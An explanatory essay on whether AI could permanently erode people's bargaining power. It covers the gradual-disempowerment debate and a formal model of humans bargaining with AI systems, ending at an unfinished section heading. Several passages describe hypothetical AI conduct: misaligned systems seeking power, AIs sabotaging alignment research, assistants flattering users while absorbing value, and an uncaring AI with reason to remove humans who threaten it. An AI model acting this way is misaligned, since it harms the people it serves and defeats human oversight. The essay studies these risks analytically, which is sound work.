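# Will AI permanently weaken people's bargaining power with governments and companies?

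## What bargaining power is and where ordinary people get it

Governments, employers and other large organisations set most of the terms on which people work, pay tax, rent homes and buy services. One person has little say over these terms, but many people still get tolerable ones, partly because the organisations need their labour, taxes, military service, purchases and everyday cooperation. AI systems may come to supply much of this instead. The question is whether most people would then be less able to get fair terms, and whether they could ever win back what they had lost.

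Bargaining power is a party's ability to get favourable terms from another party, whether in formal talks or through what each can do to the other. A tenant who has never haggled with a landlord still has bargaining power if the landlord would struggle to find another tenant. Leverage is something a party can withhold, or harm it can inflict, that the other side cares about. A powerful institution is a government, large company or similar body that sets terms for many people who each have little influence over it.

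The statement that AI will permanently weaken people's bargaining power contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that bargaining power would fall under general AI integration, meaning the use of AI across most economic and political work, including production, administration, policing and negotiation. A model or a historical parallel can support this claim even if nobody knows whether such integration will happen. The second is that the fall will happen. Judging how likely that is requires forecasts of technology and politics, above all of how close the world will come to full automation, the point at which machines can do all economically valuable work at least as well and as cheaply as people. The third is that the loss would be permanent, meaning that those who suffer it would have no realistic way to reverse it. This is a much stronger claim than saying the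 loss would last a long time.

Long periods of weak bargaining power can end. In Britain, labour productivity began to climb around the middle of the eighteenth century. Wages rose substantially only from the middle of the nineteenth, when demand for labour, trade unions and the vote had strengthened workers' position, according to *Unit 5 The rules of the game* in CORE Econ's free online economics textbook. But AI might remove the demand for labour that helped British workers, so we can't infer from their case how a future loss of bargaining power would end.

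### Outside options and the split of gains

A party's outside option, or disagreement point in bargaining theory, is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement. Nobody with a free choice accepts less, so a voluntary deal gives each side at least its outside option.

Suppose a firm and a worker together produce output worth 100. Alone, the worker could get 20 and the firm 40. Working together creates a gain of 40 over the 60 they would have apart, and if they split that gain equally, the worker ends with 40 and the firm with 60. The rule is:

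worker's pay = worker's outside option + ½ × (joint output − both outside options)

Suppose the firm now buys an AI system that does most of the worker's job, so it could get 80 without the worker. The worker is as skilled and productive as before, but pay drops to 20 because the firm loses nothing if the worker refuses. In a more favorable case, AI also makes the pair more productive, so they produce 200 together and the firm could get 120 without the worker.

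| | Joint output | Firm's outside option | Worker's outside option | Gain to split | Worker gets | Worker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40% |
| AI replaces the worker | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| AI also raises joint output | 200 | 120 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 25% |

In the last row, the worker earns more than before AI but gets a smaller share of the output. Pay rose because joint output grew by 100 while the firm's outside option grew by only 80, and the worker got half the difference. So in this simple setting, AI raises workers' pay if it adds more to what people and machines can produce together than to what machines can produce alone.

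The equal split is an assumption, and it often overstates the worker's share. Employers usually propose the wage, and usually to several applicants at once. CORE Econ explains that an employer who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer keeps the whole gain. The worker would then be at 20 from the start, with nothing further to lose to AI. People whose pay is now well above their next best alternative have the most to lose. CORE Econ calls the value of that alternative "structural power" and uses "bargaining power" only for the ability to win a share of the gain. Both affect the terms people end up with, and the broader definition above covers both.

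There is also some doubt about how outside options work. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compares the usual method, in which outside options shift every deal, with a strategic analysis, in which they matter only if a bargainer would really go elsewhere. The strategic prediction did well in the experiment. Applied to the firm and the worker, it gives them 50 each at the start, since neither would do better by leaving. Once the firm can get 80 alone, it insists on 80, leaving the worker with 20. With joint output of 200, the firm takes 120 and the worker gets 80, which is more than the table shows, though the worker's share still falls from 50% to 40%. The biggest difference is in when the worker starts to lose. On the strategic account, a mediocre AI system does not affect wages, because the firm would not really choose it over the worker, and losses begin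 only once the firm would.

The option to automate can lower pay even if firms never use it. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) models an economy in which a firm with an unfilled post can either hire for it or automate it. The option to automate makes the unfilled post more valuable to the firm, which weakens workers in wage talks. Across US industries over two decades, the paper found that cheaper computing equipment was associated with larger falls in real wages where jobs were more exposed to automation. It was also associated with more vacancies and lower unemployment. The paper studies ordinary automation over the business cycle, and the employment result might not carry over to machines that can do nearly everything.

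### Sources of leverage

People care about more than wages and can withhold more than work. Drago and Laine's essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025) argues that citizens have bargaining power because leaders need them for both the economy and the army, and warns that AI could end that dependence. Some sources of leverage are much more exposed to such a change than others.

- Work gives leverage only while an employer would lose something by going without it. Full automation would end that. Competition among workers weakens it long before then, since an employer with twenty equally good applicants does not need any one of them.
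- Taxes tie a government's income to its people's earnings, which gives it a reason to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay. This depends on economic need too. A rentier state, funded mainly by income from a resource such as oil and not by taxing its people's work, already has less of that reason.
- Military service depends on an army's need for soldiers. That is a separate need from the economy's, and it could end sooner or later than the need for workers.
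- Spending matters to companies wherever the money comes from. For most people it comes from wages, so this leverage shrinks along with work unless some other income takes the place of pay.
- Votes do not depend on economic need: an unemployed person's ballot counts as much as an engineer's. They do depend on elections that really decide who governs, and people disagree about whether a state that no longer needed its citizens would go on holding them.
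- Legal rights, such as the right to refuse a job, to sue or to enforce a contract, also belong to people whom nobody wants to hire. They are worth as much as the courts and officials who uphold them.
- Property can bring in income whether or not anyone wants its owner's labour, and so raises the owner's outside option. It does nothing for those who have none, and like legal rights it needs enforcement.
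- Exit means leaving an employer, a supplier or a country, and it works only if there is somewhere better to go. A worker who quits needs another employer who wants people. In one of the models in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), even small firms that rely on human skill can hold wages up. When large AI-run firms undercut them and they close, human wages fall to the outside option.
- Strikes withhold work, so they depend on someone needing it. Blockades, mass protest and other kinds of disruption impose costs directly, and people without jobs can take part in them.

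That difference between withholding and disrupting matters once the need for labour is in doubt. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) separates the leverage you have because the other side depends on what you supply from the leverage you have because you can harm it if talks fail. Mohseni measures that harm relative to what the stronger party can produce. A protest that would close a small factory may be a minor loss to a company a thousand times the factory's size, so disruption becomes less effective as the other side grows richer, unless the protesters' ability to disrupt grows as well.

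Work gives people bargaining power when someone needs it and they are free to refuse. Forced labourers may do work of great value, but where institutions protect property and not workers' rights, they receive only enough to keep them alive and compliant, as CORE Econ describes. Few employers need pensioners, yet in many democracies pensioners have secure incomes and considerable political influence. This suggests that votes and legal rights can give people considerable power by themselves, although pensioners live among a large working population that pays for their pensions and expects the same treatment later.

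### Income, organisation and the party across the table

A person's income and bargaining power can move in opposite directions. Someone living on a generous public payment may be well off but have almost no leverage if the government would lose nothing by cutting it. The last row of the table is a milder case. Economists track how output is divided using the labour share, the part of total income or output paid to workers as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital, meaning productive assets other than human labour, such as machines, data centres, software and land, and the financial claims on them. A build-up of AI capital cuts the labour share if capital and labour are gross substitutes, meaning that having more of one raises its share of total income, and raises the labour share if they are gross complements. The labour share is a useful gauge, but it doesn't measure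 what people win through voting or the courts.

The firm in the example could promise today to pay 40 for ever, but once it can get 80 alone, it has a strong reason to reopen the deal. A party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, which is called a commitment problem. Bargaining also doesn't protect what people had before. Mohseni stresses that it guarantees each side only its outside option, which can get worse. If AI also took over the odd jobs that gave the worker a fallback of 20, and the fallback dropped to 10, the equal split in the replacement case would give the worker 15.

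People can get much better terms by bargaining together than alone, even when their alternatives are the same. CORE Econ's *2.2 Changing the rules* describes a company, Bunker, that pollutes a town and offers its residents just enough to stop them leaving. Leaving is worth 50 to a resident, so the company offers conditions worth 51. If leaving were worth 80, it would offer 81. In a later version, from CORE Econ's *2.4 Sharing the economic benefits*, leaving is still worth only 50, but the residents can organise, take over the town government and restrict emissions. To avoid that, the company agrees to terms worth 110 to each side. The same text reports that wages in US households with union members were 10–20% higher than in other households, though some of that gap may be due to the kinds of jobs that have unions rather than to organising.

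Organisation helps because it stops the other side from playing people off against one another. In Mohseni's model, when several identical groups can supply what the stronger party needs, each group gets no more than it could have got without a deal, however much the stronger party needs the supply. A coalition that controls the whole supply can get more. But if machines can supply the same thing, even a united workforce gains no leverage by withholding its work, and must rely on votes, rights or disruption.

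It also matters who gains the bargaining power that ordinary people lose. As long as an AI system does what its owner wants, people are bargaining with the owner. For example, an insurance company gains bargaining power if it uses an AI agent, a system that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, to argue down claims. A policyholder could in principle use an agent too. If AI systems came to pursue goals that nobody had given them, owners could also lose bargaining power, and taxing or regulating the owners would not restore it. "People" can also be too broad a term, because the few who control something AI systems need, such as the supply of advanced chips, could keep their bargaining power long after most workers had lost theirs.

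### How far AI had spread into work by late 2026

By late 2026, many people used AI at work, but only for a small part of what they did. In the United States, 45% of workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Fewer than 3% of job tasks were done with it by more than half of the workers who do them. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that workers used it in 6.3% of total work hours, with time savings of 2.2%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms were more likely to use it. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly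 Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reported from Gallup survey data that AI users were also more likely to hold good jobs already. These figures all measure use, but if Leduc and Liu are right that the option to automate weakens workers before anyone takes it up, bargaining power could shift well before the figures rise.

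## The argument that institutions will stop needing people

Two 2025 works set out the argument at length. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over society without any AI system suddenly seizing power. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, focuses on the incentives of governments and companies. In both accounts, people can lose influence without anyone intending it, through decisions that each make sense to the firm or ministry making them.

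Broken into steps, the argument is:

1. Institutions treat people well partly because they need them.
2. AI removes the need, by supplying the work, revenue and military strength that people now supply.
3. Competition punishes institutions that go on relying on people.
4. Losses of economic, political and cultural influence reinforce one another.
5. The influence that people lose is also what they would need to win it back.

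If all five are true, people lose influence over institutions and cannot regain it.

Bargaining power would fall even if only the first three were true, but the loss would be permanent only if the last were true as well. Handing over decisions is not enough to make it permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could end human life or human control, people often delegate decisions but keep the power to change the objectives, the rules or the person in charge. Shareholders, for example, leave the running of a company to its managers but can still replace them.

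### Who loses, and to whom

Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence in the economy, the state and culture. In the economy, AI systems replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions, so people lose their wages and their say in what gets produced. In the state, politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them, and other AI systems carry out the laws. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the result as an effective bureaucracy without working channels for democratic participation.

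In culture, AI systems would come to produce most of what people read and watch. Besides manipulation, the worry is that societies would lose a check on harmful beliefs. Until now, a society whose beliefs made its members sick, idle or childless would fall behind its neighbours, because it depended on their work. If machines did the work, those beliefs would no longer put it at that disadvantage. The researcher Tom Davidson, who disputes much of the paper in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, calls this a great point.

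People might live well at first even as they lose bargaining power. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, described the likely sequence in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Goods and services get much cheaper, and people live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes later, when growth makes a basic resource such as land or energy scarce. People would discover how little leverage they had only when someone wanted their land. A family's acre could by then support a vast amount of machine activity, and a government or public that values the activity more may see the family as wasteful.

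Drago and Laine give two reasons why a powerful institution spends money on people. People bring it a return, through taxes or profits, and they affect its hold on power, through votes or credible threats. A government that taxes earnings gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they raise earnings. A technology company that is short of programmers pays high salaries and provides perks such as free laundry. If AI does the work, the return on such spending disappears, much as it does for some governments that get their revenue from oil.

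This argument holds even if people will always want some jobs done by humans, which is a common reply to it. Parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but Drago and Laine argue that the government would have less reason to fund the school, and that the parents, without wages, could not pay for it themselves. They suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies, which they expect to climb as AI companies grow and wages shrink. That share averaged 11.5% in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

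The two accounts disagree about who ends up with the power. Drago and Laine fear that most people will lose it to owners and rulers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans in general will lose it, including the presidents and chief executives who are nominally in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human influence from 0 to 1 but leaves open how people share it, so the same score could describe a world run by everyone or by a few hundred people. Who holds power matters for bargaining because ordinary people can still tax, sue or threaten a powerful owner who is able to grant concessions. If no human really directs the institution, there may be nobody who could agree to better terms.

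In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) separately reached a similar conclusion. He argues that financiers, skilled workers and labourers have depended on one another throughout history, and that capable AI and robots would end this dependence. Elites would then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Carvalho asks who controls the people who control the AI, which puts his essay closer to Drago and Laine. He presents the scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely bad outcome.

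### Is it need that makes institutions treat people well?

"Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told Wiblin. In his account, democracy spread because countries whose citizens had schooling and a say in politics could field stronger armies and produce more.

Carvalho's own history complicates this, because it suggests that governments gave way partly because workers were dangerous. He writes that industrialisation brought upheaval and the threat of socialist revolution, and that the advanced economies built welfare states to avert it. This explanation and the one based on governments' need for workers may both be right, and they are hard to separate because the people who worked in the factories could also revolt. If governments mainly responded to need, full automation would remove their reason for generosity, but if they mainly responded to danger, that reason would remain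 for as long as people could cause trouble.

Drago and Laine's second reason why institutions treat people well is that people can affect an institution's hold on power. This raises the same difficulty for their conclusion, because even if people's labour became useless, they would be powerless only if their votes and threats failed too. Drago and Laine argue that threats would fail because a government with advanced AI could spot almost any conspiracy and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. They are less sure about votes. They expect autocracies to succumb and think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the same outcome, so their argument is more a warning than a prediction for countries with real elections.

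Duvenaud thinks that losing work could endanger political freedom. Governments can tolerate road blockades and mass marches today because most people have jobs to go to. If 30% or 40% of the population had unlimited free time, and AI to help them organise, he doubts that any state could allow protest as effective as today's. Governments would also lose a reason for restraint, because they would no longer need people to move around freely and get to work. The ability to disrupt looks like the leverage most likely to survive full automation, but it might provoke governments into a crackdown that removes it.

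Duvenaud also expects people to turn on one another. If everyone lives on a fixed amount of public money, a group that successfully argues for more leaves less for the rest, and nobody gains from a neighbour's education or free speech. He concedes that this fails if people can increase the total by acting together. That seems a large concession, because a single national payment gives everyone who receives it a common interest in raising it, and state pensions have united old people more often than they have divided them.

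### Would AI really remove the need?

Carvalho expects this wave of automation to differ from earlier ones because displaced workers may have no higher-skilled jobs to move into. Industrial machines took over manual tasks that people were never especially good at, and workers moved to jobs that required intelligence. AI competes for those jobs too. He adds that people might get worse at their work, because fewer will learn a skill if it brings less reward and there are fewer successful people to copy. In that case, machines would overtake people sooner than forecasts predict, because forecasts usually assume that human ability stays fixed.

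People's leverage depends on whether any work remains that only people can do, and on how many people can do it. Drago and Laine allow that manual work may hold its value until robots improve. AI is also likely to strengthen some workers' position for a time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone. During that period, workers who are good at using AI could gain bargaining power while colleagues who do the same job without it lose theirs, and average wages would not show either change.

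### Owners, voters and misaligned AI

Davidson objects that if people own the AI systems, it is not obvious why they should lose control of anything. He describes his critique as rough notes after a couple of days with the paper. Wages would vanish, but the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned wages, companies could make more of them so quickly that their pay would fall to roughly what it cost to run them, and governments could tax anything above that. AI might supply culture, but people with money would decide what to consume. The human share of income and influence therefore need not shrink, although it could become far more concentrated.

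Davidson's strongest objection concerns the state. He asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control when they would have AI advisers able to warn them and every reason to listen. He concludes that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue something other than what people want from them, or end with a small number of humans holding power. He guesses, without a calculation, that all humans losing power while AI remains aligned is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

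This is a serious objection to the claim that humans in general would lose influence, but it offers most people little reassurance. Davidson rejects that claim but in effect accepts much of Drago and Laine's fear. He agrees that governments would lose an incentive to serve citizens whose labour they did not need, and he regards rule by a small group of capital owners, executives and officials as a real risk. People who own no shares and hold no office would lose bargaining power in his version too.

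Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit replied that the scenario does not require misalignment if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. It would require misalignment only under a far more demanding definition, in which an aligned AI does what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. He also asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would have moved towards dictatorship. Davidson replied that officials would see this coming and change the system's goals. That seems right for officials who agree with one another and act early, but much less certain for a large government in which every ministry distrusts the others.

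Ownership is also weaker protection than it looks, because it depends on enforcement. Today, most people who lose their savings can work to earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension cannot. If everyone lived on capital income or public payments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and a single confiscation, fraud or change in the law could do lasting damage.

Duvenaud gives two examples of owners who lost out. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and kings once had absolute power but became figureheads. Kings are a poor example of a gradual process, because rivals took their power by force or the threat of it. Parliament's side defeated Charles I in a civil war and executed him, and James II lost the throne in a revolution. This looks more like the sudden takeover that Kulveit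 and colleagues set out to avoid. The aristocrats fit better, since they kept their property while other people's new wealth outgrew theirs. Even so, Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small income from the machines forever.

Voters might direct AI in their own interest even if they owned none of it. Duvenaud answers that every party would promise to protect jobs, but none would have a workable way to slow automation because each would face the same rivals abroad. He adds that voters get no direct say on matters governments consider vital, and that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. But voters could ask for a share of the proceeds instead of trying to stop automation, and a government can tax a fully automated company without slowing it much. Drago and Laine reply that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for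 a basic income could fall behind one that did not. They don't estimate how far behind, which would depend on the size of the tax and whether the companies could move.

Davidson then tries to build the best case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms selling adapted products. The AI systems do not seek power, but they use part of what they produce for purposes that no person cares about. The people who rely on them most still get ahead of others, so they adopt beliefs that excuse the waste and choose assistants that flatter them. The minority who want honest advice shrinks. At the extreme, a user gets less than 1% of the value and the systems absorb the rest.

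He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large change in culture unlikely. He also doubted that AI could stay half-aligned for long. Millions of AI researchers, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, could work on the problem for companies and would probably solve it unless they were sabotaging the work. In that case, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

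The two sides are closer than their exchange suggests. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom", the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100. But he thinks the most likely future is one where people gradually lose some influence and then either fail to align a later system or suffer a much faster takeover. His figure covers all these routes combined, not just the gradual one.

### Competition and the speed of organisational change

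A company that involves people in every decision may have higher costs and act more slowly than its rivals, and if the difference is big enough, it will lose business to them. The same reasoning applies to armies and, less directly, to governments. An institution might therefore stop relying on people even when its leaders would prefer not to.

Davidson points out that competition rewards a business for letting AI run it, but gives no obvious advantage to AI that keeps the profits. A business whose owner never interferes and just collects the dividends can compete as well as any other. So competition could eliminate human employees and managers but leave human owners in place, which is again the outcome that Drago and Laine describe. Davidson also thinks the pressure could be contained, because governments can regulate companies, only a few countries lead in AI, and rivals who deal with each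 other repeatedly have reason to cooperate. However, in his best case for the other side, he notes that each country would want to inspect the other's AI before trusting it to keep an agreement, and neither would want to be inspected.

A separate objection concerns pace. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed at which society is transformed will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly AI's capabilities improve. They give medicine as an example, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They still expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative.

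The objection that change will be slow weakens the premise that AI removes the need for people, at least in the near future. Even after a capable robot goes on sale, a hospital will need its nurses until it has rearranged its wards, satisfied its regulator and settled who is liable for mistakes. The objection also weakens the premise about competition, because rivals face the same delays and a hospital that keeps its staff will not immediately fall behind. It does not weaken the premise that institutions treat people well because they need them, or the idea that different losses reinforce one another. It also does not address how a government would behave once the reorganisation was complete.

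If the change takes decades, people can still use their votes and labour to secure protections while both count. Davidson argues that a gradual danger can be studied and dealt with as it appears, so much of the work could wait. That is too relaxed if bargaining power is lost early, because the best time to demand protections is before governments and companies can do without people. Leduc and Liu found that the mere option to automate can lower pay. But if automating would take ten years of reorganisation, it is a weak threat in this year's wage talks, so the slowness of organisations should protect workers to some extent.

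Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and ask, for example, whether drug testing could be made faster. Many delays occur because an institution needs someone's agreement, such as a regulator's approval, a doctor's signature or a court's ruling. Reform could remove the delay and keep the human authority, or remove both. For people's bargaining power, whether they keep that authority matters more than how many years the reform saves.

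### Do the losses reinforce one another?

In the proposed loop, companies that earn more from AI spend more on lobbying, and laws come to favour automation. People who talk mainly to AI systems get used to the idea that AI should decide, and object less when it does. But links of this kind could also preserve people's influence. Voters with political power can tax companies, and people with money can pay for media that serve them. Since people begin with considerable influence in all three areas, something would have to tip the loop in the harmful direction. The loss of paid work is the obvious candidate, so this premise depends heavily on the one about need.

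Culture is the hardest part to judge. Davidson expects it to correct itself, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will copy those who flourish. Kulveit answers that this takes people's preferences as given, when whoever produces most of the culture influences what people want. People with hardly any money already shape the opinions of very rich people through social media. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But companies already compete to produce clickbait, so human ownership alone doesn't guarantee content that serves the people who consume it.

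Evidence from actual use is beginning to appear, but it bears on the question only indirectly. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes deferring to an AI system from being disempowered by it. Taking a chatbot's advice may be sensible, but it becomes disempowering when it leaves the user with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. The paper describes the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear as more permanent and structural, because people would have fewer ways to act on their values even if their judgement were sound. Records of conversations can show people handing over their judgement, but not whether governments and companies have stopped responding to it.

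Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance, which has repeatedly followed disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines between 1830 and 1834. He expects similar resistance to AI, perhaps as a conflict between people who make their living from the AI industry and people it has displaced. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more strongly and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy.

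These examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, and the machine-breakers lived in an economy that needed enormous numbers of workers. According to his summary, Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. Jedlička's better point is that the expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity". People resisting at that stage would still have work to withhold, and they could change the laws under which AI later spread. Those changes might not be for the better, since the opposing side would also be organising.

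### What evidence would bear on each premise

All five premises make claims about the world that evidence could support or undermine, some far more easily than others.

| Premise | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions treat people well partly because they need them | Rights and public services shrink where a state comes to need its people less, even though they can still vote and protest | Groups whose work nobody needs keep good terms for generations |
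| AI removes the need | Pay and hiring fall in exposed jobs while output rises, and governments draw less of their revenue from wages | Companies that use the most AI go on hiring, and new work appears for the people they replace |
| Competition punishes reliance on people | Organisations that keep humans in decisions lose ground to similar ones that do not | Rules that require human control last, and those who follow them stay competitive |
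| Losses reinforce one another | Places that lose jobs to AI later lose political influence as well | Job losses lead to stronger unions, new parties or protective laws |
| Lost influence is what people would need to recover | Past groups recovered only while someone needed their labour | Groups with little economic value won rights through votes, courts or allies |

Testing the first premise requires historical evidence, and care in separating the effects of institutions needing people from the effects of fearing them, since many people were both useful and dangerous. Wage and hiring figures can test the second premise year by year. Nobody can directly observe whether a loss is permanent, as the last premise claims, because even a loss that has lasted fifty years could still end. The last premise also involves a judgement that data cannot settle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes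 that any assessment of lost influence depends on which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Two people could agree about every wage and election result and still disagree about whether a citizen with a vote, a comfortable public income and no prospect of work has lost something essential.

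## A mathematical model of bargaining when one side no longer needs the other

Institutions may treat people well because they need them. Mohseni works out how much need is enough in a simple case where two parties, the human population and a population of AI systems, divide a fixed stock of resources. Most earlier work on bargaining between people and AI compared peace with war. Mohseni compares the peaceful deal with life before AI, and shows that a deal can be better for both sides than a fight but still leave people worse off than if AI had never existed.

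### The parts of the model

People get a share x of the resources and the AI gets the rest, 1 − x. How well people live on their share depends on s, the productivity of resources in their hands:

people's payoff = 1 − e^(−s × x)

The payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off, because the first resources people get matter more to them than the last. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, which gives a payoff of about 0.63. AI raises s, so people can live as well as before on a smaller share, x_h. If s is 5, x_h is 0.2, because a fifth of the resources used five times as productively gives the same payoff of 0.63.

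The AI's output depends on its capability, κ, and on whether people get enough to keep their work, institutions and infrastructure going. The minimum share they need for this is x̄, assumed here to be 0.1. If people get at least x̄, the AI produces κ for each unit of resources it holds. If they get less, it produces only a fraction θ of that. So θ measures how independent the AI is of people. When θ is 0, the AI can produce nothing without them, and when θ is 1, they add nothing to its output.

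The deal also depends on four other quantities:

- δ is the cost of conflict for people, the fraction of their old payoff that they lose if the two sides fail to agree. With δ at 0.5, their outside option is half of 0.63, or about 0.32.
- γ is the cost of conflict for the AI, the output it loses if talks fail, as a fraction of the most it could produce. Mohseni mostly sets this to zero.
- p is the AI's strength as a bargainer, from 0 to 1, and covers advantages such as patience and speed. Mohseni calls it bargaining power, but it leaves out the effect of outside options, so it is narrower than bargaining power as defined earlier.
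- α is alignment, the weight the AI gives to people's payoff as against its own goal. At 0, the AI gives people resources only to get something in return.

### How much need is enough

Suppose the AI does not care about people at all, so α is 0. Alone, with all the resources, it would produce θ × κ. In a deal that keeps people working, it produces κ × (1 − x). It gains from the deal only if x is below 1 − θ, the fraction of output that people's cooperation adds. People gain only if x is above x_h, and they can contribute only if x is at least x̄. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other therefore exists only if:

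θ < 1 − (the larger of x̄ and x_h)

In the example, the limit is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If θ is 0.7, a share of 0.25 gives people a payoff of 0.71 and leaves the AI with 0.75κ, more than the 0.7κ it could produce alone. If θ is 0.85, the AI will give up at most 0.15 of the resources, which gives people a payoff of only 0.53. People still do useful work, but it no longer supports their old standard of living.

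The condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because a more capable AI produces more both with people and without them. Even an AI a thousand times as capable as today's would have to pay people well if it depended on them enough.

People who can harm the AI can regain some of the bargaining power they lose when it depends on them less. If they can inflict a loss of γ, the most the AI will concede rises from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. With θ at 0.9, people who could deprive the AI of 15% of its potential output might get up to a quarter of the resources. But the AI would then be better off if people did not exist, so it would have a strong reason to remove the threat.

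A value of θ below the limit makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. To find the deal that the two sides reach, Mohseni uses a standard rule from bargaining theory, a generalisation of the equal split between the firm and the worker. It picks the share that maximises

(people's gain)^(1−p) × (AI's gain)^p

where each gain is what that side gets above its outside option. With δ at 0.5, the example works out as follows.

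| AI's independence θ | AI's strength p | People's share | People's payoff (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | close to 1 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

As p approaches 1, people's payoff falls to their outside option or the payoff from x̄, whichever is greater. In the example that is 0.39, far below their starting payoff, and it would be the same even if θ were 0, meaning the AI could produce nothing without them. A very strong bargainer gives people only enough to keep them working. The floor depends on how much people would lose in a conflict. It is 0.39 if δ is about 0.38 or higher, but if δ is 0.2, people could refuse anything worth less than 0.51.

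### Companies and governments as the other party

An AI system that remains a tool has no interests of its own to bargain for. In that case, Mohseni reads the second party as whoever controls the AI, and α as how much those people care about everyone else. This is the reading that applies to powerful institutions. A government's θ would be the fraction of its revenue and military strength that it could keep without its people's work and service. A company's γ would be what strikes, boycotts and lawsuits could cost it, relative to its output. People can lose out in this version of the model without any AI system misbehaving, so it is closer to Drago and Laine's fear than to Kulveit and colleagues'.

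The model only partly matches real bargaining. People in the model start out owning everything, whereas most workers never owned the factory, so the figure of 0.63 has no direct counterpart in a wage negotiation. The ceiling still applies, because an institution that cares nothing for people will not give them more than the value they add or can destroy. But unlike the uncaring AI in the example, the people who run institutions have relatives, reputations and consciences, and some face elections, so α is unlikely to be exactly zero.

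Competition between institutions helps people, but only up to the same ceiling. If two AIs bid for people's cooperation and only one can have it, they push people's share up to 1 − θ, the point at which the winner gains nothing by winning. Similarly, ten companies competing for workers will pay them the full value of what they add, so workers who add very little will still be paid very little.

### Suppliers who can replace one another

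So far the model has treated people as a single bargainer. If identical groups instead compete to supply the AI, each gets only the 0.32 it would get with no deal, because the groups undercut one another. If one asks for a payoff of 0.6, another offers the same work for 0.55, and so on down to 0.32. To get more, suppliers need a chokepoint, which is something the other side must have and cannot get elsewhere.

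Mohseni computes a case in which 5% of the population controls such a chokepoint, such as the supply chain for AI chips. Even with no care from the AI, this elite stays above its old position until θ reaches 0.92. The other 95% need an AI with α of 0.81 to stay above theirs when θ is only 0.5. The gap is this large because the example assumes that the majority bargain less effectively and would lose more in a conflict. If they had the elite's values for both, they would need no care from the AI at that θ. The example is therefore more useful as a warning that the average person can be above the old position while most people are below it.

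Many governments hope to control AI through the supply of chips and data centres. This may well preserve human leverage, but that leverage belongs to the governments or companies that control the supply. A factory worker benefits from it only if its holders pass the gain on.

### Fixing terms before the need ends

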